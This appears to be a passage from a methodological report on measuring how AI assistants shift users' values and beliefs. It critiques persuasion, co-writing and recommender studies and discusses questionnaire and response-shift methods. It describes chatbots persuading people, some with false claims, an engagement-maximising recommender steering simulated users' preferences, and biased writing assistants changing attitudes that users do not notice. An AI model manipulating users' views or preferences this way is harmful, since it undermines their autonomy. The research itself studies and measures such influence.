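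In another experiment, the researchers instructed the model to persuade people using only accurate claims. The share of plainly false claims made in favor of the theories fell to about 6%. Belief in the theories still rose by 4.6 points when the model argued for them and fell by 11.0 when it argued against them, a gap of 15.5 points. But the two groups heard different selections of facts, and each might have responded sensibly to what it heard.

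Another strength of their design is that it assigned the direction of the argument at random. By contrast, the chatbot used by Teng and colleagues tried to lower ratings above the midpoint of the scale and raise ratings below it. Extreme first ratings tend to be followed by more moderate ones even if nothing happens in between. This pattern, called regression to the mean, would have looked like persuasion in both directions. It wouldn't have shown up in the neutral conversations, because the acts in them started at an average of 5.58 on the nine-point scale, too near the middle. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule out this explanation. With random assignment, people pushed up and people pushed down would have had similar starting ratings, so regression couldn't have explained a gap between them.

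Costello and colleagues didn't include a control group. They assumed that without persuasion, beliefs would have stayed about the same, because in earlier experiments people who talked to an AI system about something unrelated hardly changed their beliefs. The figures for each direction of persuasion depend on that assumption, but the gap between them doesn't, because any shift that would have happened anyway is the same in both groups and cancels out.

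### Two baselines for recommender systems

A developer may want to predict a system's influence before release, when no exposed group exists yet. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt at this for recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos a user sees. They tested their method only on simulated users.

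In Carroll and colleagues' approach, the designer names some preference changes that seem fairly safe and treats large departures from them as a reason to investigate. This avoids having to define a bad change. The two baselines are the user's initial preferences and their natural shift, which would ideally be how their preferences would develop if they could see all the available content and choose freely among it. Since nobody can see all of it, Carroll and colleagues approximated the natural shift with a recommender that picks content at random.

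To measure distance from a baseline, they scored each item the user chose in two ways. Let *x*ₜ describe the item chosen at step *t*, *u*ₜ the preferences the user has by then, and *s*ₜ the preferences they would have had under the baseline. An item's value to the user is the product of preferences and item, so the distance is

*D* = Σ E[*u*ₜ·*x*ₜ − *s*ₜ·*x*ₜ], summed over all steps.

For Bob, the converted conspiracy theorist, *D* is large because he enjoys content he would originally have hated. Because *D* compares enjoyment of the chosen items rather than the preferences themselves, two very different sets of preferences can have a distance of zero if they value those items equally.

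In the simulation, certain preferences made users' choices more predictable, and predictable users were easier to engage. A system trained to maximise long-run engagement duly pushed users' preferences towards one spot. The table gives total engagement, averaged over 1,000 simulated runs and scored by three sets of preferences:

| What the system maximised | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural-shift preferences |
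|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run engagement, with a penalty for leaving the baselines | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The first system was the best of the three when judged by the preferences of the users it had changed. The items they chose were worth almost nothing by their initial preferences, so its distance from the initial baseline was 7.49 − (−0.08) = 7.57. For the penalised system the distance was 5.28 − 6.21 = −0.93, which means that the chosen items were worth slightly more by the users' initial preferences than by their later ones. Carroll and colleagues call the loss in engagement slight, although it is almost 30%.

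These results assume perfect knowledge of how users' preferences change. A real developer would have to estimate that from behaviour, and when Carroll and colleagues did so, the first system's score by initial preferences came out at 1.28 instead of −0.08. The estimate made the most manipulative system look safer than it was, though it still ranked below the penalised one. The researchers also built the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, and assumed they knew how users choose between items. The results therefore show that the method can work, but they don't measure how much real systems change people.

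They also warn against only minimising the distance from initial preferences, because the system would then actively try to keep people as they are. A large distance therefore only shows that a change needs a closer look. Daniel's enjoyment of jazz after weeks of attentive listening, for example, would score badly against his initial preferences.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight notions of alignment in 2024 and found problems with using natural shifts in preferences as a target for a system. The natural shift is still useful for measuring how much the system influenced someone, which is a separate question from whose preferences should count.

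The baseline is harder to define for an assistant than for a recommender. Researchers can compare a recommender's choices with randomly chosen videos, but random answers would be no use to Maya. Without the assistant, she might have thought the decision over alone, searched the web or phoned her sister, and each would have changed her differently. If researchers compare the assistant with no help, they may therefore attribute to it an effect that a phone call would also have had. They need to say which alternative they are using as the baseline, and ideally choose the one that people would have used.

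### When everyone already uses an assistant

For many people, a baseline from before they used an AI assistant may no longer exist. Teng and colleagues cite an estimate of 900 million weekly ChatGPT users. If Maya has used an assistant for two years, the record from that morning, though made before one conversation, already reflects the influence of hundreds of earlier ones.

An experiment with people who already use assistants measures the effect of one more conversation. Suppose that assistants move their users by 0.6 over the first few months and then have no further effect. A trial among established users would find no effect, even though the assistants had already moved every participant. People who still don't use assistants are a doubtful comparison group, since they probably differ from users in age, work or trust in technology, and may be changing in different ways.

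Existing recommenders had already influenced their users, so in 2022 Carroll and colleagues proposed inferring a person's initial preferences from later behaviour, then simulating how those preferences would have developed under another system. The model of how people change limits how accurate the result can be.

A better option is to record people's values before they first use an assistant and follow them afterwards, which drug researchers call a new-user design. People who haven't started yet can serve as the comparison group. Roth and colleagues warn against using people who started earlier, because the assistant's effect on them may still be growing. If the early starters move another 0.2 towards their careers in the month when a second group starts and moves 0.1 the same way, subtracting the early starters' change from the second group's gives −0.1. The assistant would then appear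 to push people away from their careers, even though it pushed both groups towards them.

New users may also start because of an event that would have changed their priorities anyway, such as a parent falling ill. Measuring them several times before they start can help to reveal whether their priorities were already changing. But Roth and colleagues note that tests for earlier trends often lack the statistical power to detect a real one. And if the groups do diverge beforehand, *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) explains that the cause may be anticipation, trends that were never parallel, or both. The safest approach is to recruit people who want access and randomly assign them to get it now or in three months.

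With established users, researchers can instead ask a randomly chosen half to stop for a while. If their priorities drift back, continued use was probably maintaining the change. If their priorities stay the same, the result is ambiguous, because people keep what they have learned and persuasion can last. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate persuasive effect remained a month later, so a break of a few weeks doesn't return people to their state before exposure. Stopping also has its own effects, because people may turn to friends or search engines instead.

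Researchers can also compare different ways of using an assistant, which doesn't require a group with no exposure to AI. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a trial in which people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Some were assigned personal topics, some were assigned non-personal topics, and others chose their own. At the start, participants recorded whether they would take a personal problem to AI or to a person. Comparing the groups can show how the effects of personal conversations differ from those of other conversations, but not how AI use in general has affected people.

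### When influence spreads

People who never use an assistant still talk to people who do. If Maya's sister had spent the previous week discussing careers with an assistant, she could have passed on the assistant's emphasis during their phone call. Rahman and colleagues cite research in which AI influence spilled over into unrelated interactions between people.

Suppose that some people in the invented study's no-help group had friends in the conversation group, and that talking to them raised the no-help group's change from 0.1 to 0.25. The estimated effect would fall from 0.6 to 0.45. If the influence spread completely, both groups would change equally and the estimate would be zero, even though the assistant's influence would then be greatest. The estimate can also be too high, if people who don't use assistants react against the views of those who do.

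Researchers can reduce the influence that one group has on the other by assigning whole families, workplaces or towns, so that most people's close contacts are in the same group. This makes a study less precise than its number of participants suggests. Twenty workplaces with fifty people each provide a thousand questionnaires but only twenty independent assignments, so the researcher has to account for this when calculating the uncertainty. Even a town is too small a unit for influence that spreads through national media or a shared culture.

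### What a group average says about Maya

An average effect of 0.6 can arise in very different ways. Everyone might have moved by 0.6, or three people in ten might have moved by 2 while the rest didn't move. Or half might have moved by 1.7 towards their careers and half by 0.5 towards their families. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, the average effects were about the same size in both directions, but 16% of those who heard arguments against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it.

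Even those percentages measure changes, not effects. The assistant's effect on a person is the difference between how they turned out with the conversation and how they would have turned out without it, and we can observe only one of those. If Maya moved by 0.7, she might have moved just as far without the assistant. She might also have moved the other way, in which case the assistant's effect was more than 0.7.

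Measuring Maya repeatedly would help a little. If her weekly score had stayed between −0.2 and 0.2 for two months, then jumped to 0.7 and stayed there, ordinary fluctuation would be unlikely to explain the jump. But we couldn't tell from the scores whether the cause was the conversation, the job offer itself or her father's health.

For effects that fade quickly, a researcher could randomly choose the days on which Maya discusses her decisions with an assistant, then compare her scores on those days with her scores on the others. This makes Maya her own comparison group and could detect a recurring tilt like the one from the salary talk. It wouldn't work for what she realised about her sister, because that would still affect her on days without the assistant.

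## Measuring values before and after talking to an AI assistant

The invented study assumed a questionnaire that scores how much weight people give their careers relative to their families. The closest real instrument is the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-RR), which Shalom Schwartz developed to measure the values in his theory. Rahman and colleagues used it in the experiment where people's priorities shifted after a conversation and had almost returned to where they started by the next task.

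### Schwartz's circle and the questionnaire

In the current version of his theory, Schwartz distinguishes 19 values and arranges them in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as achievement and power, have compatible aims, so people who care about one tend to care about the other. Values on opposite sides of the circle conflict. The 19 values form four main groups:

- self-enhancement, which includes achievement and power
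- openness to change, which includes independence and novelty
- self-transcendence, which includes caring for people close to you and concern for everyone else
- conservation, which includes security, tradition and conformity

Self-enhancement lies opposite self-transcendence, and openness to change lies opposite conservation. Researchers also divide the circle into two halves, personal focus (self-enhancement and openness to change) and social focus (self-transcendence and conservation). Maya is choosing between these halves, because the job offers achievement and novelty, while staying serves her father's welfare and her sense of duty.

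The PVQ-RR contains 57 short portraits of people, three for each value. Respondents rate how much each person resembles them, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). A portrait from a shorter version, which *Beyond stone and timber* used in research on historic buildings, reads: "Being very successful is important to them. They hope people will recognize their achievements." Respondents can therefore report an ambition without having to call themselves ambitious.

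Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022), in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, tested the questionnaire on 53,472 people and found that it measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of groups. It is therefore good for describing what people value, but detecting a change over half an hour is harder.

### Asking twice without repeating the questions

People who see the same portrait twice in half an hour may remember their first answer and repeat it. Rahman and colleagues avoided this by dividing the 57 portraits into three parallel forms, each with one portrait per value. Participants answered a different form each time.

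Parallel forms are useful only if they give similar scores. In a preliminary study, 100 people answered all three forms, and their scores for the four groups of values on each form correlated between 0.88 and 0.97 with their scores on the whole questionnaire. But average scores for self-enhancement and openness to change differed by up to 0.37 points between forms, about as much as the effect the researchers later found. If everyone had answered the forms in the same order, a difference between forms could have been mistaken for a change in values. The researchers varied the order in the same way within every group of participants and adjusted for the form in their analysis.

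This protects a group's average much more than an individual's score. Scores on two forms answered by the same person correlated at about 0.79 on average. If the score for personal focus is about that consistent, one person's score would typically differ by half a point between two forms even if their values hadn't changed. The average effect in the experiment was smaller than that, so an assessor who gave Maya one form that morning and another that evening could learn very little from the difference between her scores.

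### Centring

Some people give high ratings to almost everything. Someone who rates every portrait 5 and someone who rates every portrait 3 express the same priorities, since neither puts any value above another. Researchers therefore subtract each person's average rating from their scores, a step called centring. A centred score measures how important a value is to someone compared with their other values.

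Suppose Maya answers the questionnaire twice, and each of the four groups contains the same number of portraits. The only thing that changes is that she rates self-enhancement two points higher in the evening:

| | Morning rating | Morning, centred | Evening rating | Evening, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-enhancement | 3 | −1 | 5 | +0.5 |
| Openness to change | 4 | 0 | 4 | −0.5 |
| Conservation | 4 | 0 | 4 | −0.5 |
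| Self-transcendence | 5 | +1 | 5 | +0.5 |
| Her average | 4 | 0 | 4.5 | 0 |

Maya rated self-transcendence 5 both times, but her centred score for it fell from +1 to +0.5. Centred scores always add up to zero, so one can't rise unless another falls.

Whether that fall means anything depends on the question. If Maya has to choose between her career and her father, the relative weights matter, and her father's welfare has lost some of its lead. But it would be wrong to report that she now cares less about other people. An assessor needs to look at both kinds of score. (Schwartz's manual, *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data* (2016), specifies which analyses should use centring and which shouldn't.)

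The same thing happened in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues. After the conversations, centred scores for self-transcendence fell, mostly because participants rated other portraits higher. Uncentred scores fell by only 0.01 to 0.20 points, while the average rating of all the portraits rose by 0.07 to 0.26.

This problem doesn't affect the main result. Rahman and colleagues subtracted each person's average for the social half of the circle from their average for the personal half. Centring lowers both averages by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same. In the table, Maya's personal focus rises from −1 to 0 whichever columns we use.

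### A conversation that wasn't meant to persuade

Participants in the experiment gave written advice on three real dilemmas from the online forum Reddit and filled in one form of the questionnaire after each. One was the job offer that resembles Maya's. In another, an 18-year-old with a sports scholarship wanted to be a personal trainer, but his stepfather wanted him to study law. In the third, a 23-year-old who did most of the caring for a younger sibling with a learning disability had agreed to rent a home two hours away. The order of the dilemmas varied.

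Participants used AI only in the second task. Three groups of 50 each talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions to act as a "thinking partner" and not recommend anything. Every conversation began with the same message, asking what was worth considering. The remaining 50 participants read a fixed text that restated the considerations already in the dilemma.

At the start, all four groups leaned towards social focus. After the second task, the three conversation groups leaned towards personal focus. The table shows how much further they moved than the readers did. The last column, *d*, is the movement divided by the standard deviation of people's starting scores, which was 0.837.

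| Model | Extra movement towards personal focus | *d* |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Claude | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Gemini | 0.31 | 0.37 |

Most of the change came from higher scores for self-enhancement. Other researchers have found that the models' answers lean towards the values of Western, educated and wealthy populations, and Rahman and colleagues suspect that the models passed this leaning on. That would explain why three companies' models had the same effect. But the three groups also shared instructions and an opening message, either of which could have produced a common effect.

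Alternatively, the conversations may have drawn people towards an even balance, since the average participant began on the social side and ended near zero. Rahman and colleagues could check this in their existing data by looking at the participants who began on the personal side, as some must have. Those people should have become less personal if the conversations had a balancing effect, and more personal if the models were tilted that way.

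In the third task, which involved no AI, the conversation groups scored between 0.06 points below and 0.08 points above the readers. The conversation groups' return toward where they started explains only part of this. Their scores fell by 0.20 to 0.27 points between the second and third tasks, while the readers' scores rose by 0.11, which closed about a third of the gap. Perhaps advising one stranger after another on such dilemmas slowly makes anyone's focus more personal. With 50 people per group, a small lasting difference could also have gone undetected.

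One difference did appear by the third task. How sharply people ranked some values above others had come to vary less in the conversation groups than among the readers. Rahman and colleagues found no sign that participants had come to share the same ranking. Still, an average can return to roughly its old level even if some individuals do not.

The experiment is consistent with several kinds of influence. The conversations may have drawn attention to ambition without changing any belief, which would fit how quickly the effect faded. They may also have raised considerations missing from the fixed text, which added nothing new to the dilemma. Or participants may have thought harder, since the conversations took almost four minutes longer than the reading. Simple deference is less likely if the models followed their instructions and made no recommendation. Participants' opinions of the AI didn't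 predict how far they moved, so there is no sign that trust or liking explains the shift.

We also don't know whether the shift affected anyone's advice. Rahman and colleagues measured how closely the advice resembled the conversation, but they didn't score which option people recommended. Unlike Maya, the participants had nothing at stake. Someone deciding about their own father might be harder to influence because they know the situation well, or easier because they talk for longer and reveal more.

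### A conversation meant to persuade

Teng and colleagues measured people's judgments of specific acts rather than their priorities. Each participant rated the immorality of eight acts on a nine-point scale and talked with a chatbot for five minutes after each rating. In four of the conversations, the chatbot tried to change the rating the participant had just given. In the other four, it chatted about something unrelated, such as whether the participant preferred dogs or cats.

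Of the 47 people who returned two weeks later, 26 had experienced pushes in both directions. Their average ratings were:

| Conversation | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued that the act was worse | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Unrelated talk | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

Regression to the mean could produce this apparent effect, because the chatbot argued for lower ratings when people started above 5 and higher ratings when they started below 5. Ratings in the control condition held steady, but their average was near the middle of the scale, so falls in high ratings and rises in low ones could have canceled out. Suppose someone's settled view of an act is 6, but on any given day they might answer 5, 6 or 7. If they answer 7, the chatbot argues for leniency, and their next answer will be 6 on average even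 if they ignore everything it writes.

The researchers' overall "persuasion index" has the same weakness. After the persuasive conversations, any change in the chatbot's intended direction counted as positive. After the control conversations, which were on unrelated topics, every rise counted as positive and every fall as negative. Regression to the mean would therefore raise the index for the persuasive conversations but largely cancel out for the control.

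Teng and colleagues conclude from a supplementary analysis that regression to the mean doesn't explain their results. They compared control acts first rated above 5 with the acts the chatbot had argued to excuse, and control acts first rated below 5 with the acts it had argued to condemn. Immediately after the conversations, only the ratings the chatbot had tried to change had moved.

That is good evidence of an immediate effect, but a conversation about cats is an imperfect control. People who have just talked about cats probably remember the rating they gave five minutes ago and repeat it, while people who have just discussed the act have a reason to rate it afresh. Their new rating may be less extreme even if the assistant didn't push them toward a different view. A balanced conversation about the same act would be a better control.

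The analysis is weaker for the following two weeks. Ratings of the control acts that had started above 5 also fell, which Teng and colleagues attribute to regression. Ratings of the acts that the chatbot had argued to excuse had already fallen and now stayed about the same, so the effect relative to those controls shrank, though Teng and colleagues take the stable ratings as a sign that the persuasion lasted.

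Measuring how much of the effect remained would require comparing the total change, from the first rating to the last, for acts with similar first ratings. The paper doesn't report that comparison. A lasting effect is still plausible, especially for the acts the chatbot argued for condemning, whose ratings rose by almost 1.5 points, but its size is unknown.

The claim that the effects grew stronger over two weeks has even less support. Teng and colleagues base it on effect sizes, but the ratings at two weeks didn't differ significantly from those right after the conversations. The reported effect sizes are also inconsistent. For the acts the chatbot argued people should condemn, the two-week value of *d* is 2.069 in the abstract and 2.269 in the results. For the persuasion index, the reported immediate value is 0.181, but a standard calculation of *d* for paired measurements, which divides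 the *t*-statistic by the square root of the number of people, gives about 0.49.

Teng and colleagues also infer that participants were unaware of the influence, because they rated the persuasive and neutral chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. But people can notice that someone is trying to change their mind and still like them, and "convincing" may mean something different in a chat about pets. The simplest check would have been to ask participants what they thought the chatbot was trying to do, but the published procedure includes no such question.

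The chatbot's instructions give some idea of whether participants' values changed or only their beliefs about the acts. It was told to argue for leniency by raising points like the pressure the person was under, what they didn't know and whether the harm could be undone, and to argue for strictness by raising foreseeable harm and the duties of the person's role. Many of these points concern the facts of the case. Participants knew only one sentence about each act, so a conversation could easily change what they believed had happened.

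The experiment might contain a partial test of this. Three of the eight acts involved favouritism: a manager promoted a relative, a judge took on a friend's criminal case, and a player passed the ball only to close friends. If the conversation about the manager made someone care less about impartiality, they should also have become more lenient towards the judge and the player. If it only persuaded them that the manager had an excuse, their views of the other two shouldn't have changed. The flat control average can't show which happened, because it combines many acts and both directions.

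Ratings of how much punishment each person deserved are a weaker clue. They didn't fall significantly after the chatbot argued for leniency, and after it argued for strictness they rose significantly only at the two-week follow-up. We might expect someone who had come to care less about fairness to want milder punishments too. Teng and colleagues explain the difference by noting that the chatbot was instructed to change only the immorality ratings, and that punishment is a separate kind of judgement. Whether or not they are right, the result fits a change in particular verdicts better than a change in underlying values.

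So the experiment doesn't rule out that participants changed their beliefs about the case, changed how they prioritize their values, deferred to a chatbot that seemed to have thought about the matter carefully, or came to mean something different by a rating of 7.

### Why one effect faded and the other may have lasted

Rahman and colleagues measured general priorities after a conversation with no intended direction, while Teng and colleagues measured judgments of particular acts after deliberate persuasion. Their different findings about how long a conversation's influence lasts therefore don't necessarily conflict.

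The follow-up questions also differed. Rahman and colleagues used a new dilemma and new portraits in the third task, so participants had no earlier conclusion to recall. Teng and colleagues asked about the same eight acts again, so someone who had decided that the manager wasn't so bad could remember that decision two weeks later, even if whatever had led them to it had faded.

Whether anyone was trying to change the priorities may matter too. Rahman and colleagues cite a review of 25 experiments that set out to change people's value priorities, mostly with small to medium effects. The effect of one 30-minute exercise was still detectable four weeks later. So these changes can outlast a single task, at least when researchers target particular values.

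Both patterns could occur in one person. After the evening of salary talk, Maya's career might matter more to her for an hour before her priorities return to normal. If she accepts the job within that hour, the decision will remain, but a questionnaire the next morning would not show the change in priorities that led to it. Measuring her values both straight after the conversation and later is therefore better than measuring them once, because the early measurement shows what might have affected her decision and the late one shows what lasted.

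### Assistants that finish people's sentences

An assistant can also influence people while they write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. According to Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, these participants were twice as likely as people who wrote without AI to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant, and were more likely to say afterwards that they held the same opinion.

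As with the ratings of immoral acts, these opinions could have changed because participants changed their beliefs, such as how social media affects teenagers, or their values, such as how much weight to give free expression. The suggestions may have contained arguments that participants hadn't considered. Participants may also have persuaded themselves by writing, much as people in the experiments with altered survey answers found reasons for opinions they had never expressed.

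Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 2,582 people, described in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. The topics included standardised testing in schools, the death penalty and whether people convicted of serious crimes should be able to vote (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). Participants who wrote with a biased assistant again moved towards its position.

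According to the summary by Rahman and colleagues, the interactive assistant also moved attitudes more than the same suggestions did as static text. This is an information-matched control. Both groups could read the same suggestions, so part of the effect must come from how people used them, not from their content alone. Writers may read a suggestion more closely when it continues their own sentence, or come to think of an accepted suggestion as their own idea. Closer reading would still be a response to arguments, so the result doesn't prove that the assistant bypassed anyone's reasoning.

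### Warning people about the influence

Rahman and colleagues report that most participants in the experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues were unaware of the influence, and that warnings apparently did not reduce it. The trouble with hidden influence may therefore not be only that people can't take it into account. Mor Naaman, who worked on these experiments and the 2023 study, called the influence "the subtlest of manipulations" in an interview with Science News.

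This is a problem for the idea that awareness protects people. Writers who get a general warning know that the assistant is biased, but they still have to work out which of their thoughts came from it and how far to correct for them. An assessor therefore shouldn't assume that the assistant didn't tilt Maya's views just because she had read that AI systems can be biased.

Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, tried giving people more specific information. They asked 149 people in India and the United States to write two short texts with suggestions from GPT-4o. The topics included a favourite food and a request to a boss for leave. Before writing, some participants saw a bar chart of the AI's "values". The researchers had made the chart by asking GPT-4o 15 questions from the World Values Survey, an international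 opinion survey.

AI suggestions made up 36% of the average text when people didn't see the chart, and 24% when they saw it without first answering questions about their own values. Two other groups answered the same 15 questions themselves before seeing the AI's values, and one of these saw the two sets of answers side by side. Both groups also used a smaller share of AI suggestions than people who didn't see the chart, but the differences were not statistically significant. Gao and colleagues had expected the side-by-side comparison to work best. They suggest that it may have made the AI seem more like a person, and so more trustworthy, or that participants may have found it too simple.

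The reduction could come from the chart, from the order of the tasks, or from both. People who saw no chart answered the questions about their own values before they wrote, whereas the group with the clear reduction saw a chart and answered them afterwards. The groups that saw a chart and answered the questions first are a fairer comparison, but their results were less certain. The reported statistics also appear to treat each person's two texts as independent, which would make the main result look more certain than it is.

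Even if the chart works, it may do so by making people warier of the AI in general, or more interested in writing something of their own, rather than by helping them spot a bias. Gao and colleagues found that most of the suggestions were neutral with respect to the values in the chart. The chart's content may have mattered, since among people who saw it, those whose social values differed more from the AI's used fewer of its suggestions. But people with different values may find the suggestions less useful even without the chart.

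The results on warnings and charts are compatible because they concern different outcomes. The experiments with biased assistants measured whether people's attitudes changed. Gao and colleagues measured how much AI text people kept and asked about their values only once, so they can't tell whether anyone's values changed or whether the chart prevented it. A writer can reject a suggestion after reading it and still be influenced by it. To find out whether the chart protects people's values, researchers would have to ask participants about their values before and after writing with an assistant that has a known bias, and show the chart to a random half of them.

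## Checking that the person still means the same thing by the questions

Comparing a person's questionnaire answers from before and after a conversation works only if they understood the questions the same way both times. A good conversation can change how they understand the questions, because thinking hard about an idea often alters what a person means by the word for it.

Suppose an interviewer asks Maya how important independence is to her, on a scale from 1 to 6. She answers 4 on the morning of her conversation and 4 again that evening, but she means different things by independence. In the morning she means paying her own way. By the evening, after thinking about her sister, she means deciding for herself what she owes her family.

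### Alpha, beta and gamma change

In 1976, Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager, who studied efforts to change how organisations work, distinguished three kinds of change that two sets of answers can reflect:

- **Alpha change** is real movement on a fixed scale, with the concept also fixed. Maya cares more about paying her own way than she did, and her answer rises from 4 to 5.
- **Beta change** means that the person has recalibrated the scale. Maya hears about people who gave up almost everything for their independence, and a level of concern that she would have rated 4 in the morning now seems worth only a 2.
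- **Gamma change** means that the person has redefined the concept, as Maya did when independence stopped being about money.

*The Measurement and Control of Beta Change* (Bedeian, Armenakis and Gibson, 1980) gives workplace examples of beta and gamma change. Beta change occurs, for example, when someone rates a manager's behaviour 2 and later rates identical behaviour 3, with the same concept in mind. Gamma change occurs when, for example, a training course alters what they understand by "peer leadership", and comparing their ratings from before and after the course is then almost meaningless.

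Beta and gamma change can even make an improvement look like a setback. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) recounts a 1979 study by Howard and colleagues of a programme meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, but in interviews they described the programme as beneficial. Howard and colleagues suggested that participants had begun to judge themselves by a different standard. Similarly, an assistant that helped someone notice their prejudices might appear from a questionnaire to have made them more prejudiced.

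### Response shift in health research

Howard and colleagues called this effect "response shift". Health researchers took up the idea partly because people with life-threatening illnesses often report a stable or improving quality of life. *Integrating response shift into health-related quality of life research* (Sprangers and Schwartz, 1999) describes it as a change in a patient's internal standards, values or concept of quality of life. For example, someone who rates their back pain 5 out of 10 might rate the same pain 3 after the worse pain of a kidney stone. Someone disabled in a car crash might come to give relationships more weight than physical abilities when judging their quality of life.

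The second example, a change in value priorities, complicates a study of quality of life, but it is what an assessor of AI influence wants to detect. Vanier and colleagues' definition fits both purposes. They say response shift occurs when change in the thing researchers want to measure doesn't fully explain the change in scores. If researchers want to measure Maya's priorities, response shift includes a change in how she uses the scale or understands the words, but not a real change in her priorities.

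Response shift often affects results. Verdam, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of response shift on change in patient-reported outcomes*, reviewed 173 health studies that had looked for it, 89 of which gave enough information to compare conclusions with and without adjusting for it. Adjusting changed at least one conclusion in 69% of those 89 studies, usually about the size or statistical significance of a change, and changed the conclusions for 41% of individual results. It changed a decision, such as whether a treatment works, in only 8% of the studies, though few had considered decisions at all. About half of the 173 studies relied on people's ratings of their earlier selves, a method that has its own problems.

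### Maya rates her earlier self

Howard and colleagues proposed asking people, after the programme, to rate how they had been before it. Health researchers call this a "then-test". Suppose that in the evening, after rating the present importance of independence at 4, Maya rates its importance to her that morning at 2. She now has two change scores:

before-after change = 4 − 4 = 0

retrospective change = 4 − 2 = +2

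The first is right if she used the same concept and the same scale both times. The second is right if she applied her evening standard to both ratings and accurately remembers what mattered to her that morning. If so, the gap between the 4 she gave the morning at the time and the 2 she gave it in retrospect shows how far her standard moved.

Poor recall could produce the same gap. People often infer what they used to be like from what they are like now and how much they think they must have changed. Vanier and colleagues note that people who wrongly expect to have gained a skill tend to remember being worse at it than they were. If Maya thinks of that evening as a turning point, she may assume she cared less about independence beforehand.

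McPhail and Haines (2010), in *Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change*, tried to separate response shift from faulty memory in 101 older patients at a hospital in Brisbane. Patients rated their health from 0 to 100 soon after admission and again just before discharge, typically more than five weeks later. At discharge they also rated how their health had been at admission, and then tried to recall their original answer.

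| Rating | Average |
|---|---|
| At admission | 63.2 |
| At discharge | 72.5 |
| Admission health, rated at discharge | 45.7 |
| Admission answer, as recalled at discharge | 47.5 |

The before-after improvement was 9.3 points, but the retrospective improvement was 26.7. McPhail and Haines then corrected the retrospective figure for the error in each patient's recalled answer, which reduced it to 11.0. They concluded that recall bias accounted for much of the difference.

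The close agreement between 9.3 and 11.0 is weaker evidence than it looks. Their correction is

adjusted change = (discharge − retrospective) + (recalled − admission),

which rearranges to

adjusted change = (discharge − admission) + (recalled − retrospective).

The last bracket averaged only about 2 points because patients gave nearly the same answer to both questions about the past, so the adjusted figure had to be close to the before-after figure. Poor memory would produce this result, as would patients recalibrating, forgetting their original number and guessing it using their new standard. Some patients may not have distinguished the two questions, since they were answering the same questionnaire for the third time in one sitting.

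The recall question is still worth asking Maya. If she thinks she answered 2 that morning, her adjusted change is 2 + (2 − 4) = 0, and her retrospective rating is doubtful. If she correctly recalls the 4 and says she meant something else by it, the adjusted change stays at +2 and the case for a response shift is stronger.

*Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases* (Taminiau-Bloem, Schwartz and colleagues, 2015) casts doubt on the other assumption, that people apply one standard to both ratings when they make them together. In the study, 24 cancer patients thought aloud while answering seven questions before radiotherapy, at the end of it, and retrospectively. The researchers compared five aspects of the thinking behind each answer, such as what patients took the question to mean and what they compared themselves with. The thinking differed in 401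 of 701 comparisons between answers about the present and the past given in the same interview. It differed in 382 comparisons between answers given weeks apart about the patient's state at the time. One woman said she was "a little" tired at the end of treatment and had been "a little" tired before it, but she meant a loss of energy in the first answer and being out of balance because she felt tense in the second.

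In 102 of 162 cases, the retrospective answer also covered a different period from the original answer or described the patient's condition differently. Some of these mismatches arose because the original answer was about the wrong period, so not all of them were memory errors. The sample was small and the coding strict, but the study gives good reason not to assume that a retrospective rating is more accurate than the original. Maya has to remember only that morning, so her memory should be better, but she may still exaggerate how much she has changed.

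### Fixed cases and her own words

An interviewer can check Maya's scale by asking her to rate two invented people whose circumstances don't change. Priya always pays her own way but asks her parents before every big decision. Tom lives on his parents' money but ignores their opinions. Maya rates how important independence is to each of them, once in the morning and again in the evening.

If Maya's ratings of Priya and Tom both fall by a point, she has probably recalibrated the scale, and the interviewer can adjust her rating of herself by the same amount. If Priya's rating drops from 5 to 2 while Tom's rises from 2 to 5, Maya has probably redefined independence, and no adjustment of the scale will make her two ratings of herself comparable. The method assumes that she pictures Priya and Tom the same way each time and judges them by the standard she applies to herself, though she may be stricter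 with other people.

The control acts in the experiment by Teng and colleagues can serve a similar purpose. Their average rating stayed steady, which is evidence against everyone having shifted their use of the nine-point scale in the same direction.

Asking Maya to explain her terms is the most direct way to find a changed concept. Before each rating, she could write down what independence means to her and give an example. People who don't know which explanation came first could then judge whether the two describe the same idea. This method works better for people who express themselves well, and writing the morning explanation might lead Maya to rethink the idea before the conversation. In the evening, she might also borrow the assistant's words without changing what she means.

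The written definitions let the interviewer hold the concept fixed, much as the conditional question about her father held a belief fixed. In the evening, the interviewer reads out her morning definition and asks how important independence in that sense is to her now. Suppose she answers 4. With her retrospective rating of 2, that completes the comparison:

| What "independence" means | Importance that morning | Importance that evening |
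|---|---|---|
| Paying her own way | 4 | 4 |
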